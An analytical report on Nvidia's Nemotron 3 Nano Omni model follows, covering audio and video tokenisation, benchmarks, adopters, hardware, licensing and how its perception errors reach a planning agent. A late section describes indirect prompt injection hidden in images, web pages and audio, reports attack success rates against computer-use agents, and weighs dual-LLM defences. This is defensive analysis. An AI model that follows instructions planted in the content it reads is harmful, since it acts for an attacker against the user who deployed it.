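The software takes frames from the video, often one per second, and Omni's vision encoder converts them to tokens. The audio encoder mixes the sound down to one channel, measures it every 10 milliseconds and condenses every eight measurements into one token. Each audio token covers 80 milliseconds, so one second of sound produces 12.5 tokens.

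After Omni interleaves the audio and video tokens, the words "this one" are near the frames that show the cursor on the third project. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* does not explain how finely the model interleaves them. The model cuts sound into 30-second clips, so it may match speech to frames less precisely than its 80-millisecond audio tokens would allow.

The model's timing is much less precise for video than for audio. At one frame per second, a warning that appears for half a second has only an even chance of being captured. A developer who needs to catch it would have to raise the frame rate and process the extra tokens.

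### How this differs from a transcript and captions

With the usual separate specialist models, the planner would receive a transcript containing "let's drop this one" and perhaps the caption "a slide listing five projects". Timestamps would let it match the sentence to the slide, but the caption doesn't mention the cursor, so the planner couldn't tell which project the speaker meant. Another query to the vision model about that frame might identify the project.

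Nvidia contrasts Omni with systems that work from transcripts and miss charts or text on the screen. This criticism is fair for systems that process only audio, but it doesn't apply to those that also caption the video frames.

The research on this is less favourable to video than Nvidia's marketing. *From Content to Audience* (2026) tested nine models on broadcast television, giving them different combinations of pictures, speech transcripts, speaker labels and metadata. Video did not consistently beat still frames. Larger models used the continuity between frames well, while smaller ones did worse as the input grew, probably because they could not handle so many tokens. The study came out before Omni, which Nvidia trained specifically on long recordings, so Omni may do better than the small models tested. But a company with a working transcript system should compare that system with Omni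 on its own recordings before switching.

A transcript also takes fewer tokens than audio. A ten-minute call contains perhaps 1,500 words, or about 2,100 text tokens, while the sound takes 7,500. People can search and correct a transcript. Many call centres record the customer and the employee on separate channels, which lets a speech recogniser label each speaker reliably. Omni mixes the sound to one channel and loses that separation, unless the developer sends each channel as its own recording.

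Audio carries information that a transcript omits, such as an angry tone or an alarm in the background. Nvidia trained Omni's audio encoder to pick up these cues as well as to transcribe speech, but did not design the training mix around call centres. Music made up 43% of the tokens in the main audio training stage, and questions about speech made up less than 10%.

### Pairing frames and dropping what hasn't changed

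Audio uses far fewer tokens per minute than video. An hour of audio takes 45,000 tokens, while about eight and a half minutes of video at one frame per second starts at about 141,000. Those 512 frames of 512 by 512 pixels account for 131,000 tokens, at 256 each. The rest are probably text labels that mark the frames.

Omni reduces the token total in two steps. First, it fuses every two consecutive frames into one block before most of the vision encoder's processing, which nearly halves the total, to about 75,000. Omni still starts from sampled stills and fuses only two at a time, so Zefr, an advertising technology company that tested the model, overstates a little when it says the model handles video natively instead of as a sequence of images.

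The second step, Efficient Video Sampling, is optional. Once the encoder has finished, Omni compares each block with the one before it, position by position. It ranks all the tokens in the video by how much they changed and drops the lowest-ranked share. It always keeps the whole first block, so the language model has a complete picture to start from. Dropping half the tokens brings the total to about 42,000, 70% fewer than at the start.

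This suits screen recordings, where a slide may stay up for five minutes with only the cursor moving. But the ranking is based on change, which is a poor guide to importance. If the meeting software also shows someone waving their arms, that movement competes with the cursor for the remaining tokens.

The loss of accuracy is very small at this setting. On four video tests that Nvidia ran with 256 frames per video, Omni's average score was 66.7 with neither step, 66.6 with frame pairing and 66.3 with both. In a separate speed test on a 512-frame video, the wait before Omni began its answer fell from 8.0 seconds to 6.0 with frame pairing and 5.3 with both. The wait falls by less than the token count partly because the encoder still processes everything that the second step later drops.

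Dropping more than half begins to hurt, especially on LongVideoBench, which tests questions about long videos. All the rows below include frame pairing:

| Tokens dropped | Average of four tests | LongVideoBench | Wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 67.2 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 66.3 | 66.6 | 5.3 |
| 70% | 65.8 | 65.4 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 65.5 | 64.8 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 63.5 | 61.0 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 61.4 | 57.9 | 4.8 |

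Nvidia calls accuracy "essentially flat" up to a 70% drop rate, but the LongVideoBench score has fallen by almost two points by then. Raising the rate from 50% to 70% saves only 0.2 seconds, so it makes little sense unless the context window is nearly full. The example command in vLLM's launch post uses 50%.

Nvidia has since developed an adaptive version for its video search and summarisation blueprint. According to *NVIDIA VSS 3.3* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch developers, Nvidia found that the adaptive version cut the input for summarising a 60-minute video by 80% and raised the number of live streams a system could handle from 13 to 19. The blueprint works with vision models such as Nvidia's Cosmos, so Omni might not gain as much. On 1 October the new version was still a release candidate.

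### How long a recording can be

With both steps, a ten-minute meeting at one frame per second takes about 49,000 tokens for the picture and 7,500 for the sound. An hour would take about 340,000 in total, well over the context window. The vLLM command sets a maximum of 512 frames, which would reduce the hour to about 87,000 tokens but leave only one frame every seven seconds. That may be enough for slides, but it would be far too infrequent for following a cursor.

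Omni also may not be able to use the whole of a recording that fits in its window, because the full window is much better tested for long documents such as contracts than for meetings. Nvidia trained it on sound lasting from half a second to 20 minutes, although the window has room for more than five hours. For sound and picture together, training began with videos under two minutes and moved on to longer ones with a context of 49,152 tokens. Only the final stage, which included the long documents, used the full window, and Nvidia froze the audio encoder throughout that stage.

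Nvidia's stated limit for one video is two minutes, so an agent would have to divide a long meeting into pieces. Overlapping the pieces by a few seconds can help keep a sentence together with the slide it refers to. The planner also has to keep track of decisions across the pieces, because Omni processes them separately and will not connect a decision with its reversal 40 minutes later.

An agent can often avoid most of this work by starting with the audio. Omni could transcribe the meeting in 15-minute parts, and the planner could pick out remarks that depend on the screen, such as "this one". The software would then send Omni video of only those moments.

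### What the scores mean for call review

Omni's average word error rate is 5.95% on a set of English speech tests. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in a correct transcript. At 5.95%, Omni's transcript of a ten-minute call of 1,500 words would contain about 89 errors.

Error rates varied widely around that average. The rate was 1.57% on clear audiobook readings, but 11.09% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, and 11.27% on Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls. At the two higher rates, the same call would have nearly 170 errors, or about one every nine words. None of the eight test sets consists of customer service calls, where poor phone lines and interruptions could cause more errors.

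Many transcription errors are harmless, but a missing "not" or a wrong digit in an account number could cause an agent to make a serious mistake. An agent that reviews calls could use Omni to find each moment when an employee seems to have promised a refund and return its timestamp. A person could then listen to those few seconds, since it would be reckless to discipline the employee based on the transcript alone.

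Omni had a lower average error rate than Qwen3-Omni, an open omni model from Alibaba (5.95% against 6.55%), but a higher one on full-length TED talks (3.11% against 2.4%). Qwen3-Omni also scored higher on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds (77.5 against 74.6). A company that mainly wants to know how a caller sounded may therefore prefer Qwen3-Omni.

### What the scores mean for meetings and monitoring

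DailyOmni and WorldSense test whether a model can use sound and picture together, as the meeting agent must. DailyOmni has 1,197 multiple-choice questions about clips of 30 or 60 seconds, and Omni scored 74.1% with reasoning on. WorldSense has 3,172 questions about longer videos, including some on where a sound came from and how events relate over time, and Omni scored 55.4%.

Both scores probably overstate how well the model would do as a sub-agent, since a planner's questions rarely come with a list of possible answers. Reasoning makes almost no difference on either test (74.5% and 55.2% without it), so a developer can turn it off and get answers sooner.

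Omni has only a small lead on DailyOmni and WorldSense, the two tests on which Nvidia advertises it as a leader. Qwen3-Omni, also an open model, scored up to 73.6% on DailyOmni and 54% on WorldSense. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.5-Omni Flash beat both models, with 81.8% and 57.8%. A company that can send its recordings to an outside provider has better options than Omni for short clips.

The compressed version of Omni may be weaker here. Nvidia's technical report gives its DailyOmni score as 74.2% in one comparison and about 71% in another, so a company should test the version it plans to run.

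These tests are even less informative about monitoring, where an agent watches a camera or live stream for something unusual. Test questions are usually about something that happens in the clip, but a security camera records hours in which nothing happens. Whether people keep the system on depends largely on how many false alarms it raises. If an agent checked a camera every two minutes, it would make 720 checks a day, and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about seven false alarms daily. Nvidia has not published a false alarm rate for Omni.

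### MediaPerf

Nvidia's claim that Omni has nine times the throughput of Qwen3-Omni comes from its own test on long videos. The settings favored Omni, which dropped half its video tokens and ran in a 4-bit format, while Qwen3-Omni ran in an 8-bit one. Each answer was 8,000 tokens long. A perception sub-agent that returns 100 tokens would spend most of its time processing the video, so Omni's advantage could be quite different.

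The MediaPerf benchmark is closer to commercial use. Nvidia describes it as an open industry benchmark that compares models on quality, cost and throughput, using real media and production tasks. Coactive, which makes AI software for searching media companies' video libraries, developed it with Nvidia, according to NAB Show (2026), the organiser of a broadcasting trade fair. Because Nvidia helped develop it, the benchmark is not a fully independent check.

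At launch, Nvidia reported that Omni had the highest throughput on every MediaPerf task and the lowest cost for video-level tagging, which means giving a whole video labels such as "cooking" or "contains alcohol". The technical report calls Omni the most cost-efficient open model for video understanding on MediaPerf, which limits the cost comparison to open models but covers more than tagging.

Nvidia did not claim a lead on quality. Its launch posts give no MediaPerf scores and do not explain how the benchmark measures quality, so buyers cannot tell from them how much accuracy Omni gives up for speed. Nvidia still listed MediaPerf among six leaderboards that Omni topped, which readers could easily take to mean that its answers were the best. The claims date from April 2026 and do not show how Omni ranks now.

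Low-cost tagging is valuable to a company that has to label millions of videos, but much less so to the meeting agent, which has to identify one particular moment correctly.

### Pyler

Pyler, a South Korean company founded in 2021, checks online videos so that advertisers can avoid appearing next to harmful ones. Nvidia named Pyler as an adopter of Omni. The model would suit this work because a video with harmless images can have a hateful soundtrack.

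Pyler's published material concerns models other than Omni. Nvidia's *Building Brand Safety for Global Video*, a customer story, describes how Pyler processes 2 million videos a day with its own model, Antares. In a campaign for the food company Nongshim, Pyler's service reduced the share of the budget spent on unsafe videos to 4.67%, compared with a benchmark of 19.3%. For another client, it checked each video in 0.011 seconds. The story mentions several Nvidia products but not Omni. Pyler (2026) also credited Antares in a press release the month before Omni's launch.

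Pyler came closest to using Omni at a hackathon that Nvidia held in Seoul on 21 and 22 April, a week before Omni's launch. According to ZDNet Korea's *파일러, 엔비디아 네모트론 해커톤 도메인 특화 모델 트랙 우승* (2026), Pyler's team won the track for specialised models by retraining Omni's predecessor, Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL. The team trained that model, which does not accept sound, on more than 8,000 videos, divided into over 25,000 segments, to find harmful content to the second and explain its decision.

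Pyler expects the technology to help automate data labelling, and Omni could plausibly do this by labelling training examples for Antares. It could also check the few videos that are difficult for Antares. But Omni is far too slow to replace Antares. Pyler's 2 million videos a day total about 60 years of material, or about 16 minutes each. At one frame per second, even with both reductions, Omni would need about 90,000 tokens per video, or 180 billion a day.

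Pyler works closely with Nvidia and has retrained a Nemotron model, but it is not known to have commented on Omni itself. The only evidence that it adopted Omni is Nvidia's list, so it belongs in the lowest of the four grades, with Foxconn and Palantir.

### Zefr

Zefr does similar work on social media, classifying posts for advertisers. Nvidia listed Zefr only as evaluating Omni, but Zefr has disclosed much more than Pyler has.

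In its press release, Zefr reports that its engineers ran Omni on Nvidia H100 processors and tested it on content from YouTube, Meta and TikTok. They also retrained it for brand safety on Zefr's own data. Zefr says the model "performed successfully" on all three platforms and that its output after retraining matched the company's classification needs. The release gives no accuracy figures and does not compare Omni with the other open models Zefr was testing.

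Zefr wants to use Omni to label a large collection of posts, then use those labels to train much smaller models that would classify hundreds of millions of posts a day. This technique, called distillation, makes sense at that scale because Zefr pays for the larger model only while preparing the training data. However, the small models can learn Omni's mistakes. If Omni regularly mistook sarcasm for hate speech, they probably would too.

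Open weights matter more to this plan than Omni's speed. Zefr points out that the provider of a closed model can change the model's behaviour or price at any time. A change in behaviour would be a nuisance for a company that needs consistent labels from month to month.

Zefr would use Omni without a planner. The model would label posts in advance rather than report to an agent during a task, so even a successful evaluation would be little evidence of how well it works as a perception sub-agent.

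Zefr's account puts it one grade above Pyler. The company planned to keep comparing Omni with other open models over the following months and has not announced a choice.

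## What does running the model require, and what do its limits rule out?

Omni runs on a single Nvidia processor, and its smallest version fits on a high-end gaming card. Companies may use it commercially for free. For many of them, the model's input limits are the bigger obstacle. Nvidia supports Omni only in English, and only for video of up to two minutes and audio of up to an hour.

### The three formats

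Nvidia offers Omni in three formats, which differ in how many bits they use to store each parameter. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 averages 8.5 and NVFP4 about 5. Nvidia lists the smallest processor that can run each one:

| Format | Size | Smallest processor | Its memory | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62 GB | H100 (server) | 80 GB | 18 GB |
| FP8 | 33 GB | L40S (server) | 48 GB | 15 GB |
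| NVFP4 | 21 GB | RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 11 GB |

The remaining memory has to hold the working data for every request in progress, so these processors suit a trial or light use. For heavier use of BF16, Nvidia recommends the H200 or B200. It also advises sampling 64 to 256 video frames per clip on processors with 40 GB of memory or less, and 128 to 512 on those with 80 GB.

Both smaller formats lose very little accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports a median drop of less than 1% for each across 25 benchmarks. NVFP4 makes no more errors than BF16 when transcribing short English recordings, but its score on reasoning about scientific charts falls from 49.1 to 48.0. The loss is slightly larger on video, where NVFP4 averaged about 1.5 points below BF16 in a separate comparison on four tests.

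Nvidia's published format comparison covers the model with reasoning off, although Nvidia recommends turning reasoning on for long documents. Small errors from compression could build up over thousands of reasoning tokens, so a company that reads contracts should test the compressed version with reasoning on.

NVFP4 also has much higher throughput. On a B200 answering questions about single images, it produced 18,200 tokens per second in total, compared with 2,400 for BF16, with each user receiving 150 tokens per second in both cases. BF16 is probably most useful as a starting point for retraining.

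### Hosted services and rented servers

The easiest way to try Omni is through a hosted service. Nvidia runs a copy on its own site, and the model is also available through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one account. A company using a hosted service doesn't need its own processor to run Omni, but it has to send its screenshots and recordings to the host.

Nvidia calls its hosted copy of the model a "trial service" and applies separate terms to it, on top of the model's licence. A company should read those terms before sending real customer calls to the service.

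A company can also rent a server and install Omni there, which gives it more control over the software and the data. The cloud provider Vultr publishes a command that runs Nvidia's BF16 version across eight B200 processors, while Nvidia's general example uses one. Eight might suit a very busy service, but a company that copied the command for a small trial would pay for far more hardware than it needed.

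### A company's own servers

Buying hardware makes more sense when the work is steady or the recordings must stay on site. Dell lists servers for Nvidia's FP8 version of the model, ranging from an R760XA with L40S processors to an XE9680 with H200s. Nvidia also supports the 80 GB A100, an older processor that some companies already own.

Nvidia's list of tested hardware includes only its own products. Open weights free a company from depending on a model provider, but it still has to buy or rent Nvidia processors if it wants a supported setup.

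Two defaults in vLLM, the program that Nvidia's examples use to run Omni, could spoil a first test and lead a company to blame the model for a setup problem. vLLM may take only about 32 frames from a video, however long it is. For a two-minute screen recording, that is roughly one frame every four seconds. The standard vLLM package also lacks the audio software, which the company has to install separately.

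### Desktop and edge machines

Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer has about 128 GB of memory, which its main processor and graphics processor share. Nvidia's example setup handles up to eight requests at once. If memory runs out, Nvidia suggests reducing the context window to 32,768 tokens, which would hold about 16 full HD screenshots. A window that size is enough for a question about one screen but not for a 100-page contract.

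Edge machines are small computers located where the data originates, such as in a robot or beside a production line. The *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* page on Nvidia's Jetson AI Lab site gives instructions for running the model on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's edge computer. The older 64 GB Jetson AGX Orin can run a different compressed version through Ollama, a program for running models locally.

The sample commands for Jetson set the context window at 32,768 or 8,192 tokens. The smaller window would hold less than 11 minutes of audio, even if no tokens were reserved for the answer. A developer can enlarge the window if there is enough memory, but the page recommends Omni for "short audio clips". An edge machine is therefore better suited to checking a photograph of a part or a brief spoken request than to reviewing a full shift of recordings.

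### Short videos, with few frames

Nvidia says the model accepts MP4 videos of up to two minutes. Within that limit, a buyer has to choose between sharper frames and more frequent ones. For full HD (1080p) video, Nvidia recommends sampling at most one frame per second and 128 frames in total. For 720p video, which has less than half as many pixels, the software can take two frames per second, up to 256 frames.

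The launch language about full HD screen recordings suggested more than these limits allow. Omni accepts such recordings only as short clips and at a frame rate far below that of film.

It is also uncertain how well Omni follows fine detail in full HD video. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, Nvidia resized the video frames used in training to between 256 and 1,024 patches each, at most about an eighth of the 8,100 or so in a full HD image. Training also included much sharper still images, which may help with sharper video. Nvidia's speed tests on long video used frames of 512 by 512 pixels, so they do not show how quickly Omni handles full HD. For small print, the software should send one sharp still, as in the support case.

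The two-minute limit is not absolute. The model card's advice of up to 512 frames at two per second would cover more than four minutes. But Nvidia trained the model on at most 256 frames per video, so a company should test it on its own recordings before exceeding the limit.

### One hour, 20 minutes or five hours of audio

The model card lists a maximum audio length of one hour, three times as long as the longest recordings in Omni's training, which were 20 minutes. The technical report's figure of more than five hours is only how much audio fits in the context window. Nvidia tested long speech on TED talks, which usually last less than 20 minutes, so the results give little evidence of how well Omni handles an hour-long earnings call. Splitting such a call into parts of 20 minutes or less would be safer.

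Omni accepts sound recorded at 8 kHz, the usual rate for ordinary phone calls. But Nvidia warns that results may be poor with distant microphones, or when speech is less than 10 decibels louder than background noise. Recording a meeting with a single microphone in the middle of the table could therefore give poor results.

Omni does not identify who is speaking. An agent that writes minutes would need another model to establish that the finance director, not a guest, approved the budget. Omni can timestamp each word, which would help the software match the transcript with that model's speaker labels. But the company would again have to combine specialist models, at least for meetings.

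### Text output

Omni produces only text, which matters little when it serves as a perception sub-agent but more when it deals with people directly. Nvidia suggests using it to verify orders at drive-through restaurants. Omni could compare a customer's words with the order on the screen, but another model would have to read the order back aloud.

Omni cannot edit images either. It could report where a card number appears in a screenshot, but other software would have to blur it.

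### English only

Nvidia supports Omni only in English, but four of the seven adopters come from places where most people's first language is not English: Eka Care (India), Foxconn (Taiwan), Pyler (South Korea) and H Company (France). These companies may therefore have to do a lot more testing and retraining than an American buyer would.

Omni has some ability in languages other than English. On OCRBench v2, which tests how well a model reads text in images, it scored 52.7 on the Chinese part and 67.0 on the English part. The two parts use different questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Stockmark also got good answers about Japanese documents from the original Omni.

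The text model inside Omni helps explain the Japanese result. Nvidia lists six supported languages for it: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Japanese. The list does not include Hindi, Chinese or Korean. The French support is encouraging for H Company, whose agents may have to read French software.

Omni is likely to find speech harder than documents. Nvidia describes multilingual speech as out of scope. The first stage of Omni's audio training used Granary, a collection of speech in 25 European languages, which would not have taught it Hindi, Mandarin or Korean, so it would need further training before it could follow Eka Care's mixed Hindi and English consultations. Nvidia also warns of possible problems with the English of some non-native speakers. It does not say which accents are affected, so Eka Care should test consultations in English too.

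Foxconn's task is easier if it wants Omni to read printed instructions, because the model can read some Chinese. Foxconn would still need to check details such as part numbers and measurements. Pyler's task is harder because hateful speech often depends on slang and tone. Pyler could have another model transcribe and translate a Korean soundtrack before Omni receives it, but the translation might remove the words that made the video unsafe.

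An outside company can retrain Omni for documents in another language, as Stockmark did for Japanese. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* guide includes two sample recipes, both for extracting information from receipts. One retrains the model fully, and the other uses LoRA, which needs less memory because it trains only a small set of added weights. To add Hindi speech, a company would have to supply recordings with transcripts and adapt one of the recipes.

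Companies would have much less of this work to do if Nvidia added more languages. But when Nvidia expanded the Nemotron family in October, it didn't announce a new Omni model or more languages for the existing one.

### What the licence allows

Omni's model card lists the model's licence as the Nvidia Open Model Agreement. Nvidia (2026) released the agreement on 2 April, less than four weeks before Omni. It allows commercial use without a fee, and this permission is permanent and irrevocable, with one stated exception. Nvidia claims no ownership of the model's output, and the agreement does not ban using that output to train other models, which Zefr wants to do.

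The exception is that a company loses its licence on the day it files a lawsuit against anyone claiming that Omni or its output infringes a patent or copyright. For example, a broadcaster that uses Omni to label its archive would have to stop using it if it sued over Nvidia training the model on its programmes. This could well happen, since Nvidia's list of training data includes about 3.2 million samples from YouTube.

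A company may sell or give away Omni, including a retrained version, if it passes on a copy of the licence and keeps Nvidia's copyright notices. If Nvidia's download includes a notice file, the company must also add a line crediting the agreement. These conditions apply only to distribution, so a hospital that retrains Omni for its own use does not have to publish the result.

The agreement does not explicitly settle who owns a retrained model. It lets a company put its own copyright statement on its changes and choose different terms for its version, which suggests the company controls what it has added. An older licence with a very similar name, the Nvidia Open Model License Agreement of October 2025, explicitly gives users ownership of the models they derive, subject to Nvidia's rights in the original.

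The older licence is worse for users in other respects. It ends automatically if they weaken a safety guardrail without putting a similar one in place, and it allows Nvidia to change the terms to meet legal requirements. Omni's agreement has neither clause. A company that only wants to use Omni is better off with the newer agreement, but one that plans to sell a retrained version should ask a lawyer about ownership.

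Both licences leave users with most of the legal risk. Nvidia provides Omni without a warranty, and users have to cover third-party claims against Nvidia that arise from their use of the model. If Omni misread a dose in a clinic's patient records and the patient sued Nvidia, the clinic could have to pay for Nvidia's defence.

### Which licence applies now

Nvidia's pages list different licences for the model. The model card and the hosted copy list the Open Model Agreement, but the Jetson page lists the older Open Model License. Nvidia's overview of its open-source work lists the whole Nemotron 3 family under a third licence, OpenMDW 1.1.

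OpenMDW is a licence from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. It covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data under one set of terms. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 on 28 May, a month after Omni's release, and reported that Nvidia would adopt it for future Nemotron releases.

The Open Model Agreement most likely still governs Omni, because the model card links to it and the announced change covered only later releases. The overview may describe the family too broadly. A company would be wise to save copies of the model card and licence when it downloads the model, and to ask Nvidia to confirm which licence applies if it plans to sell a product based on the model.

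### How much Nvidia released

Nvidia's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, a post on its developer forum, calls the model "fully open", but the release was only partial:

| Part of the model | What Nvidia released |
|---|---|
| Weights | All three formats |
| Training data | About 6.9 million image samples |
| Tools for making data | Examples |
| Training methods | Code for supervised training and a guide to reinforcement learning |

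The image collection is about 2% of the 355 million samples Nvidia counts in Omni's training data. Some of the rest was already public, but the percentages on the model card imply that about 290 million samples came from datasets Nvidia labels private.

Nvidia argues in its open-source overview that a model people cannot reproduce is "just a licensed black box". By that standard, Omni is only partly open. A company can run it, study its weights and retrain it, but cannot rebuild it from the released data or check everything that went into it.

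### The Chinese models behind the training data

Nvidia used Chinese open models to help make much of Omni's training data, as The Decoder highlighted at launch. It used them to write questions, descriptions and examples of reasoning. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to make the largest synthetic dataset it lists, which has 2.8 million computer-use samples. It made almost 880,000 more computer-use samples with help from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nvidia also used DeepSeek's document reader and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. For descriptions of sound and video, it used Qwen3-Omni, the model it compares Omni with in its speed claims.

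This may matter to organisations that choose Nemotron because they cannot or will not use Chinese models. Omni's weights are Nvidia's, and a company that runs it locally sends nothing to Alibaba or Moonshot, so a rule against running Chinese models would probably not exclude it. A stricter rule about where training data came from might.

The Chinese models could also have passed on mistakes or political bias through the text they generated. Nvidia filtered the data for quality and safety, partly with American models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3. A government agency could not inspect most of the data, so it would have to look for such problems by testing Omni's answers.

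## How do the model's mistakes reach the planner, and how can a company catch them?

Omni's mistakes reach the planner as fluent text that looks just like a correct answer. The planner may never receive the original page or recording, so it has little to compare the text with. A company can catch many mistakes by checking Omni's answers against something Omni didn't produce, such as another model's reading or the company's own records. Omni's text can also carry instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page, and a separate perception model does not block these instructions by itself.

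### Why the mistakes look right

When an older text-recognition program can't read a word, it often outputs nonsense such as "inv0!ce", which ordinary software can reject. A model like Omni guesses a blurred word from the words around it. This helps with poor scans, but a wrong guess is usually a real word or a believable number.

*VisualOverload* (2025), which tested models on crowded images, found that the models often corrected the text they read, for example by changing "accidunt" to "accident". The same tendency could turn an unusual part number into a common one. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that good benchmark scores may partly reflect skill at predicting language rather than at reading unclear text.

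Nvidia's model card acknowledges that Omni may invent content when its input is ambiguous, leave out key information, and read low-resolution text less accurately.

### Four kinds of mistake

In the earlier contract example, an amendment lowered the price per box from £1.32 to £1.20 in February, so the purchasing agent should dispute £72 of the invoice for 600 boxes.

| Mistake | What Omni returns | What the planner does |
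|---|---|---|
| Misread value | An amended price of £1.26 | Disputes £36 instead of £72 |
| Omission | The price table without the amendment | Pays the invoice in full |
| Invented detail | A start date of 1 April, when a smudge covers the real date | Decides the March delivery is too early for the lower price and pays in full |
| Wrong location | The coordinates of "Approve all" instead of "Hold" | Approves every waiting invoice |

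The planner has the best chance of catching a misread value, because the value may conflict with other information, such as a total. An omission gives the planner nothing to compare. The next screenshot would show the wrong click, but the payments may already have gone out.

The wording of the planner's question can affect how often a model makes things up. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked language models about terms and entities that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The test used only text, so the effect on documents may differ, but "Does the page show a start date, and if so, what is it?" seems safer than "What is the start date?"

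### How small error rates add up

Suppose Omni reads each page correctly 98% of the time (an illustrative figure, not a measurement) and errors on different pages are independent. The chance of reading a 30-page file without any error is then 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. For a 100-page contract, it is about 13%. To get 95% of 30-page files completely right, Omni would have to read about 99.8% of pages correctly.

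Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A faint photocopy is usually faint on every page, and one supplier's odd date format appears on all its invoices. In an extreme case, Omni could misread every page in 2% of files and none in the rest. It would still read 98% of pages correctly, and 98% of files would have no errors.

A mistake on one page can also cause mistakes on other pages in the same request. If Omni misreads a definition on page 2, it may misinterpret every clause that uses the term. A company should therefore record errors by file and supplier as well as by page, and check the rest of a file once it finds one mistake.

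### How mistakes spread between models

In *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues studied groups of vision models that passed text to one another. Early mistakes about an image tended to grow because later models relied heavily on the text. In one model, average attention to the image fell from 0.165 to 0.063 by the 20th turn. Passing on selected image tokens along with the text reduced the problem and raised average benchmark scores by about 3% for two of the models.

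Those later models could still process the image, but a text-only planner such as Nemotron 3 Super depends on Omni's text from the start. The remedy also requires changes inside the models, which a company can't make to a proprietary cloud planner.

Some mistakes get corrected along the way. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into six arrangements of language-model agents and measured how each agent responded. They used these measurements to find the agent most in need of help, then gave it retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. The tests used text questions, but they support placing a check where the error enters. For Omni, the check would come before the planner starts reasoning from a wrong price.

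Estimating the risk from earlier steps helps less. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts how likely an agent is to be wrong, given the agents before it. When agents worked in sequence, tracking risk over several steps added 0.03 to a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A clear failure message may also help. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that an agent declined to answer more often when its search tool gave a reason for refusing. By analogy, a message such as "glare covers the total" would probably be more useful to the planner than an empty field.

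### Instructions hidden in images, web pages and audio

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will process, hoping that the agent follows them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes instructions in images and audio, as well as cross-agent injection, where a compromised agent passes instructions to another. An attack through Omni could involve both.

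These attacks exist outside the laboratory. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000.

Success rates vary greatly with the model and the attack. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a 64% success rate with text embedded in photographs, but against GPT-4-turbo, which is now an old model. Seip and colleagues tested computer-use agents built on two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna. When the hidden text presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task, the attack succeeded at least once in three runs on 46.2% of tasks with Qwen, and in a single run on 38.5% of tasks with GPT. On an easier set of tasks, the rates were 4.8% with Qwen and 7.1% with GPT.

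Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, did much better, resisting all ten attacks chosen as hard. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both of them emails from an address resembling a colleague's. These results do not cover instructions spoken in a recording, and there is no known published test of Omni against hidden instructions.

### Does a separate perception model stop these attacks?

The dual-LLM pattern, an established defence against hidden instructions, separates the planner from the reader. The reader processes untrusted content but has no tools, so it can't send an email or make a payment even if a hidden instruction fools it. The planner has the tools and never receives the untrusted content.

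Nvidia's proposal looks similar but lacks an essential restriction. In a strict dual-LLM system, the software stores the reader's answer and passes it to the next step without showing it to the planner. Under Nvidia's proposal, the planner reads Omni's reply, so it receives any hidden instruction that Omni copies into its description of a page. Omni can also call tools, so a company that wants the dual-LLM protection should not give it any.

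Even the strict version doesn't stop every attack. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a hidden instruction makes the reader copy private notes into an email reply, which the planner's program then sends. The attacker has changed the contents of an action the user wanted, without adding a new one.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to computer use. Its planner writes a complete plan before anything appears on the screen, with an average of about 40 branches for situations the agent might meet. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can mislead the perception model into choosing the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Checks by other models did not reliably catch this.

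The protection also made the agent much less capable. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it, the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

Seip and colleagues' system lost less performance. It hides untrusted parts of the screen from the planner and reveals a value only after matching it with a trusted source, such as the user's contact list. No attack succeeded, and with Qwen as the planner, the agent completed 86.2% of the tasks containing injected instructions, compared with 95.4% without protection. On ordinary desktop tasks, though, completion fell from 58.3% to 30.6%, partly because some tasks depended on information the system couldn't verify.

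A separate perception model therefore limits these attacks only if the software restricts what reaches the planner. Fixed fields for amounts and dates leave little room for an instruction, but an attacker can still supply a false value in the correct format. A fraudulent bank account number looks as valid as a real one, so the company has to check it against its own supplier records. Holotron lacks this separation because it both reads the screen and chooses the clicks.

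### What Nvidia did and published

Nvidia trained Omni to decline when the evidence is insufficient, using roughly 4,000 of the 120,000 prompts (about 3%) in the reinforcement-learning stage that combined images, video and audio. Nvidia does not separately report how often Omni declines when it should, so a company cannot assume that Omni will answer "not visible" when a value is missing.

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, the first training stage to combine all input types included about 14,000 text and 9,000 image examples on safety, out of 30.5 million in total. The paper lists no separate safety set for audio or video. The next stage added 45,000 safety examples of unspecified type.

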